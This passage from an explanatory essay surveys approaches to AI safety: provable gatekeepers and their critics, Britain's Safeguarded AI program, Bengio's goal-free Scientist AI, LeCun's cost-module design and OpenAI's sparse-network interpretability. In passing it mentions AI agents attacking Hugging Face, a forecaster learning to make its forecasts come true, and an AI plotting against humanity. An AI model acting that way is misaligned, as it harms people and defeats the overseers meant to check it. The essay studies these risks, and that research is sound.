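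The proof covers every temperature and didn't require anyone to read the weights. Yudkowsky wanted to understand the AI itself, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want people to understand the part of the world it affects. They think this may be easier because a skill is often more complicated than its subject. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

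"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of its three parts (a world model, a safety specification and a verifier) by how much safety each would provide. A world model can be a trained simulator that nobody understands, a set of causal models that experts have fully audited, or a model that engineers have derived from the laws of physics. A verifier can be a handful of tests or a proof short enough for a person to read. Only the highest-ranked versions would give strong guarantees, so a system with all three parts isn't automatically safe.

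### Proofs about a model of the world

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

The refrigerator shows what he means. If someone leaves the door open on a hot afternoon, the temperature may rise faster than the model allows, and the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the chance that the model is wrong in any hour is at most 1 in 10,000, then the probability that the vaccines stay safe for 30 days, or 720 hours, is at least:

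(1 − 1/10,000)^720 ≈ 93%

The same formula guarantees only about 42% for a whole year. These figures also depend on the 1 in 10,000, which someone has to justify.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the co-authors, argues that a model can be imprecise and still be right if its ranges are wide enough. A monitor can also compare the real temperature with the prediction and hand control to a simpler backup system as soon as they disagree. This is good engineering, but the ranges can be too wide for the verifier to approve anything. That would happen if an open door could raise the temperature by seven degrees in an hour whatever the cooler did, because the permitted range is only six degrees wide.

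Another critic, Andrew Dickson, points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that existing proofs concern software and not its effects. Dickson recounts that engineers verified some properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

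Dickson is especially doubtful about proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter replied that the proposal was narrower than Dickson assumed, and mentioned machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest such machines, but they also imagine an AI that can put an upper limit on the risk from any given sequence. Engineers could plausibly build the machines. Dickson's objection applies to the AI, which people would need for protection against a new pathogen.

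The specification is at least as hard to get right. One that checks only whether a vaccine is at 5°C would accept a vaccine that expired last year. A specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice has to define harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a reliable definition would require a very detailed world model. Simpler definitions tend to fail when a capable system searches for ways to satisfy them. Designers can have a neural network recognize harm instead, but the specification then relies on whatever the network has learned to count as harm.

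Dalrymple and colleagues answer that nearly every approach to safety needs some statement of what the AI should do, and that theirs at least makes the assumptions explicit so people can dispute them. They also expect AI to help by criticizing draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. Their boldest reply, to the objection that the world is too complex to model, is that an AI could carry out a complicated plan against humanity only if the world were predictable enough for the plan to work, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a model could be inside the AI and as unreadable as the rest of it.

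### Britain's Safeguarded AI program changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a program based on these ideas, which Dalrymple ran at first. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper like the refrigerator's verifier. It also planned to fund a team that would train specialized AI to write the models and proofs.

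In November 2025 ARIA dropped the specialized AI. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new general model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would soon build models with the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the £18 million for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs. It then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA writes on its *Safeguarded AI* page that one reason was fast progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

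The program now aims to make society harder to attack, beginning with cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's ideas was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. In an earlier American military program, verified software components withstood sustained attempts by expert testers to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But writing the proofs took a great deal of skilled labor, which grew quickly with the size of the system.

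ARIA hopes AI agents can do most of that labor without anyone having to trust them, because a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 and 97 do. In the same way, a small program can check a proof that an untrusted AI took days to find. People still have to make sure that the AI proved the right thing, and Ammann expects more and more to depend on the specifications as the proofs grow.

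The program is due to finish at the end of 2027, and ARIA is taking applications for a further round of projects until October 31, 2026. If the program succeeds, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face will be able to break into fewer systems. That would be useful even if nobody learns to align such agents, though it wouldn't reveal their goals. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

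### Bengio's AI without goals

Bengio and several colleagues have proposed changing what the network learns to do. Their "Scientist AI", described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. It could help human scientists, estimate whether another AI's proposed action is dangerous, and assist research on building more capable AI safely.

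The system would consider many theories at once and not settle on the likeliest. Suppose another AI wants to change the solvent in a chemical plant. The Scientist AI has three theories about how the solvent behaves, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and they put the risk of a serious accident at 0.1%, 1% and 60%. Its overall estimate is:

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 3.3%

If the plant accepts a risk of at most 1%, the Scientist AI blocks the change. A system that used only the theory it rated most likely would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and approved the change.

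People would design the training objective, and they could read the theories if the system wrote them in a suitable form, but a trained network would supply the probabilities. If it gave the third theory a probability of 0.1% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to about 0.4%, and the change would go ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues, who discuss Bengio's method, expect such estimates to approach the right answer as the network grows and trains for longer. As with the guarantee for logical induction, nobody can tell from this how wrong the network is today.

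Bengio and his colleagues also have to stop the system from acquiring goals. An AI rewarded whenever its forecasts come true might learn to make them come true, for instance by announcing that a bank will fail, which would lead customers to withdraw their money. The researchers would therefore train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the world. They might also ask it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the forecast.

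The owner of such a system could still turn it into an agent. Hatfield-Dodds notes that a trivial loop of code can ask any sufficiently capable tool for the best action, carry out the answer and ask again. The Scientist AI could assess each action and flag the dangerous ones, but only if the person running the loop chose to use it this way and act on the results. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't show that a Scientist AI could match the agents it is meant to restrain.

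### LeCun's AI with written goals

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, wants AI to act on its own and thinks the right architecture can make this safe. In the design he published in 2022, a trained world model predicts what each possible plan would lead to. A separate "cost module" scores how undesirable each outcome would be, and the system carries out the plan with the lowest score. Engineers write the basic part of this module themselves, and the AI can't change it.

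One of LeCun's examples is a kitchen robot that must not wave its arms while holding a knife near people. If slicing a cucumber quickly carries a penalty of 2 points for time and 100 for bringing the knife near someone, and slicing it slowly carries a penalty of 5, the robot slices it slowly.

LeCun's design is close to Yudkowsky's 2001 design, which also kept the goal in one known place and derived actions from predictions. The CoinRun agent's actions did not match what it valued. LeCun's design avoids this mismatch because the planner has no preferences apart from the costs. But planning every movement is slow, so LeCun also proposed training a network to imitate the planner's decisions, and that network could learn behaviors the cost module never rewarded.

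The cost functions may also rely on parts that are learned rather than written by people. In 2025 Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, tested part of the idea with a system called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place unfamiliar objects. Researchers gave the system a picture of the goal, and it compared its predictions with that picture using numerical descriptions the network had learned. Its training, rather than a programmer, therefore determined what counted as similar.

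Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and concludes that accuracy alone can't show that a world model is safe, because errors can also enter through its memory, its evaluation of plans or its later updates. A kitchen robot might predict the position of everything on the counter almost perfectly and still overlook a person's hand behind a cucumber. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning a simpler symbolic model alongside the detailed one and measuring how far they disagree, so that a verifier could work with the symbolic model. Researchers have shown parts of this separately but haven't yet built the whole system.

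LeCun expects engineers to make such systems safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. That worked because engineers survived the failures and could examine what had gone wrong. The same should be true of kitchen robots, but Yudkowsky has always worried about a first failure that leaves nobody alive to fix the system.

### Networks with most of their weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the trained network itself readable. They kept gradient descent, which MIRI had hoped to replace, but strictly limited how many weights the network could use.

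The taxi company's model, whose weights for miles and kilometers looked like two separate charges, shows why this might help. Suppose the programmer sets the smaller weight to zero after each training step. Only the weight for kilometers remains, and training raises it to 1.875. The model still gets every fare right, and anyone can read it as "$1.875 a kilometer", which is the company's tariff in other units.

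Gao and colleagues did this with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units, so training is pushed toward keeping concepts separate.

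They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, by fixing as many units as possible at their average activity. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers disabled only the units in a circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

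One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A unit near the start of the network detects quotation marks of either kind. Another unit is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A component near the end uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Gao and colleagues could draw the complete circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

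In another task, the model had to decide whether to close one list or two when one list was inside another. It measured how deeply the lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 words or symbols would give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 would give only 0.02. By reading the network, the researchers found this flaw, which they hadn't been testing for, and correctly predicted that a long list would make the model close only one. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

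Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model sparser made it easier to read but worse at predicting text. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both readability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 had. They don't expect sparse networks ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, so to make its model readable, a company would have to give up most of the model's ability.

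They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one and learned how to translate each model's activity into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark into that of a single one and translated the change into the ordinary model's activity. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. The method might help people examine one important kind of behavior in a large model, such as deception, without explaining everything else the model does.

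Later work has supported the claim that sparse networks are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

These are still small models doing simple things. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits, which they chose because they looked easy, and each took about a day of work. They understood only part of the one that tracks what kind of data a variable holds. They acknowledge that a more capable model may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as Sutton had said of minds in general. In that case, removing weights would produce either a readable model that can't do the task or a circuit too large for anyone to follow. Gao and colleagues hope that AI could help read the larger circuits,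 and that a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 would show researchers which patterns to look for in bigger networks.
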